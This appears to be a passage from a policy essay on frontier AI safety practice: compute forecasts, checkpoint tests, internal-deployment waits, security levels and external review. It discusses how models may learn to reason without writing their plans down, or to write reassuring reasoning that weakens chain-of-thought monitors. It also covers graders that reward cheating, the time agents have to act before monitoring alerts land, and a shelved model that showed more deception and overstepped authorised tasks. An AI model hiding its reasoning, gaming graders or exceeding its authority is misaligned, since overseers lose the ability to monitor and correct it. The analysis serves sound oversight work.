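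For models past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry aim for roughly Security Level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not commit to reaching it unilaterally, though. Its own plan at that threshold includes ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development and outside review. Anthropic considers the threshold met, so the difference between its recommendation and its commitment now has practical consequences.

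#### Forecasts and checkpoints

The developer should also record a forecast of the final loss before the run. Suppose the old model has a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's scale and the new run uses 11 times as much effective compute. With the scaling exponent of 0.17 used earlier, the final loss would be 0.67 if the floor is 0.50, and 0.72 if the floor is 0.65. Jakub Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which is entirely within this range. The developer's own small runs should narrow the range considerably.

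Even an exact forecast of a model's loss leaves its capabilities uncertain. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, with tests that gave enough warning to cover a model with six times the effective compute. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its methods could not make such predictions confidently, and that one set of its tests had not been designed to provide the buffer. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still listed sudden changes with scale among the limitations of the company's case that misalignment risk was under control. A developer about to increase effective compute 11-fold or more should therefore choose safeguards for the high end of its capability forecast.

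Tests of checkpoints can then correct the forecast. At each one, the developer would:

1. Copy the model and give the copy the short final phase of training that it would have had if the run had ended there.
2. Add enough post-training for the copy to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.
3. Test it for dangerous capabilities and compare its loss and scores with the forecast.
4. Continue, strengthen the safeguards or pause, according to rules written before the run.

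If each copy took 1% of the run's compute, four tests would use less than four days of the cluster's time. The second step matters because a poorly prepared copy can look safer than it is. Some of Anthropic's early evaluations omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or try a task several times. A checkpoint test is only a partial guide to the finished model, since months of reinforcement learning may follow.

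Pausing a pretraining run is technically easy, because the developer can save the model, use the chips for something else and resume later. The bigger drawback is commercial, which is why Amodei stressed that six weeks is a long time when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that sets its stopping rules before the run will find it harder to justify dropping them on day 60, when a competitor is about to release a better model.

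#### The first internal use

The decision to use a new model internally may matter more than the decision to sell it. Inside the company, the model can write training code, run experiments and help evaluate its successor, often with access that no customer would get. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models. The pause protects the public from misuse, but it does little about a misaligned model that the company already uses internally.

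Anthropic's August report describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. When the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model for research on improving capabilities. Amodei has proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

If a company trains such a model every four months, a 14-day wait takes up about 12% of the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up half to three-quarters. Research would slow by less, since staff could keep using the previous model. Two weeks is enough to run prepared tests and read the results, but probably too short to investigate a worrying result, so the developer should be able to extend the wait without having to argue again that waiting is worthwhile.

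### Pretraining and unwritten reasoning

Large pretraining gains may also weaken chain-of-thought monitors, one of the main ways of supervising models. These monitors check a model's written reasoning, so they work best when the model has to write down any reasoning complicated enough to be dangerous.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026) found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If returns hold, the same run that makes a model more capable could therefore also let it plan more without writing the plan down, which would make its written reasoning less informative to a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that oversight of frontier models is getting harder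 and that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

At checkpoints, developers can ask a new model to answer increasingly difficult problems immediately, with no written reasoning, and record the difficulty at which it starts to fail. If it can solve problems without written reasoning that its predecessor could solve only with it, the developer should rely less on reading the new model's reasoning and more on restricting its access.

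Other monitors look inside the model. In August OpenAI introduced classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These don't need the model to write down its plans. But researchers have to train them on examples of bad behaviour, and a large jump in pretraining could change how the model represents that behaviour internally. So the classifiers, like the model itself, need fresh tests with each new base model.

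If pretraining returns fade, models' ability to reason without writing out their steps should improve more slowly, and chain-of-thought monitoring should stay useful for longer. Reinforcement learning could remove this safety advantage by teaching models to write reassuring reasoning, so developers would have to avoid rewarding reasoning for how it looks to the monitor.

### Many small updates

If returns fade, a developer might improve one base model through dozens of rounds of post-training. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give steady gains over many thousands of steps, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Each doubling of the number of steps would then add about the same gain, so a developer could test after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps. If it tested every 1,000 steps instead, most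 tests would fall late in training, when performance improves little between them.

The change from GPT-4o to o3 is a good test of different triggers. Over about a year, the score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose by 22 points with almost no change in pretraining loss.

| Trigger for new tests | How often it would have applied between GPT-4o and o3 |
|---|---|
| Fourfold rise in effective compute, judged from pretraining loss | Never |
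| Six months since the last test | Once or twice |
| Rise of five points on the index since the last test | Up to four times |

A capability trigger follows progress most closely, but only progress that the index measures. A time limit also catches abilities that the index misses, such as skill at persuasion, but it doesn't get shorter when progress speeds up. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year, so a six-month interval normally allows about seven points of untested change. At double that pace, it allows about 14. The safest rule is to test at whichever limit comes first.

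Developers have to compare each new model with the last one they tested thoroughly. Suppose a company releases an update every three weeks and each adds 1.5 points. No update is five points better than the one before, so a rule that compares neighbouring versions would never require a test. But after four updates, the model is six points better than the last tested version. Anthropic's current policy handles this well, because it compares a new release with all the models whose risks the company has already analysed. However, the policy sets the threshold at "significantly more capable" and lets Anthropic decide what is significant.

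More frequent tests could bring back the problem that led Anthropic to lengthen its interval. A reasonable compromise is to run quick automated tests on every substantial update and reserve full assessments, with experts and long preparation, for larger changes. If a quick test gives a surprising result, the full assessment should start early.

#### Checking the training tasks

Testing only the finished model would miss some of the risk. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each with a task, tools the model may use and a grader that scores the result. A flawed grader can reward cheating thousands of times before anyone looks at the final model. An environment with a poorly isolated internet connection can let the model cause real damage during training.

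OpenAI had to deal with both problems in 2026. After the incident involving Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the training environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before continuing. The company described great cost and delay to its research. It might have avoided some of this by securing the environments first.

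OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Classifiers check every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system needs these stages because models generate so many tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters that used 10^26 FLOP on its attempts would generate about 5×10^14 tokens. One false alarm per billion tokens would produce 500,000 alarms, far too many for people to review.

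OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. It adds a smaller share to a reinforcement learning run, which also uses compute for training. By the rule of thumb given earlier, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6. Monitoring therefore adds about 5% to the run's total compute if the developer trains on every attempt, and about 11% if it trains on one attempt in four.

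Speed is a harder problem. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second could write 360,000 tokens in that hour, and a large team of agents could do much more. Monitoring can limit the damage from an escape, but developers have to rely on isolation to prevent most of it.

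### When other developers catch up

If gains from pretraining faded while algorithms kept improving quickly, more developers would be able to reach any given level of capability. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI already expects advanced cyber capability to spread beyond a few American companies, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a run of 10^26 FLOP, a run the size of Magic's largest, about 10^24 FLOP, could reach it after two years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, or after about four years if it improved threefold a year.

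Anthropic's policy is least demanding when many companies are close together, because none of them has a clear lead. The company promises to delay development when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety when it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models has strong safety measures.

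The second promise also becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor independently has a 90% chance of being able to show strong safety measures, the chance that all of them can is 73% with three competitors and 35% with ten. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic defends making the promises conditional by arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises that a company would break. It also warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

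Developers should therefore state in their safety plans what they will do with a lead. For cyber capability, a developer could give defenders access first, so that they can fix software before other models can exploit it. For biology, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new weapons and share with policymakers ways of detecting them. Unlike filters on the first developer's own product, measures like these keep working after a less careful company, or an open-weight model, reaches the same level.

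### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a safety plan also needs a trigger based on the model's behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that it had shelved the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

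Neither a FLOP count nor a capability score would have revealed this. Two models can use the same compute and do equally well on difficult tasks, while one deceives its users more often. A small change in post-training could cause that difference. The decision would have been just as sensible if the model had come from a modest training run, and it is a good precedent whether or not returns diminish.

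Shelving a release after a failed alignment test doesn't by itself stop employees from using the model or training its successor on its outputs, so a failed test should also trigger a review of internal access. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a model is safe, particularly if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

Standards of this kind work better if the company writes them down before it sees the results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it generally doesn't state how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. A maximum rate of deception on tests that outsiders help choose would be easier to enforce than a general standard of acceptable alignment.

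### What to do under either outcome

Of the measures that make sense whether returns hold or fade, securing model weights comes first, because good security takes a long time to build and a theft is irreversible. If returns hold, security protects the product of a run that few others could afford. If they fade, the training recipe may be worth more to a competitor than the weights. Developers should therefore protect research code and notes about as carefully as model files. Anthropic's policy and most discussion of security put less emphasis on code and notes than on model files.

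Isolating and monitoring agents is also worthwhile in both cases, because these measures apply to reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal research, which developers will do on a large scale whatever happens to pretraining. A developer can safely postpone some other work until it has evidence from a large run. For example, it needs an elaborate schedule of pretraining checkpoints only if it plans a run far larger than its last one.

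The third measure is outside review, since nearly all the triggers described here depend on the company's own judgement that a model is "significantly" better or that a risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers receive the nearly complete report within a week of the company's board receiving it, and have 30 days to comment publicly. Their comments may therefore arrive after the decision, though Anthropic hopes to change the order.

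This rule has a gap. In its November announcement, Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of models it expects to build, but the duty to obtain a review applies to models that have crossed it, and the company says Mythos 5.2 has not. The review could therefore become compulsory only after the first such model exists and, possibly, has begun doing research. A forecast good enough to show that the threshold has been met should be enough to bring in the reviewers before the next large run.
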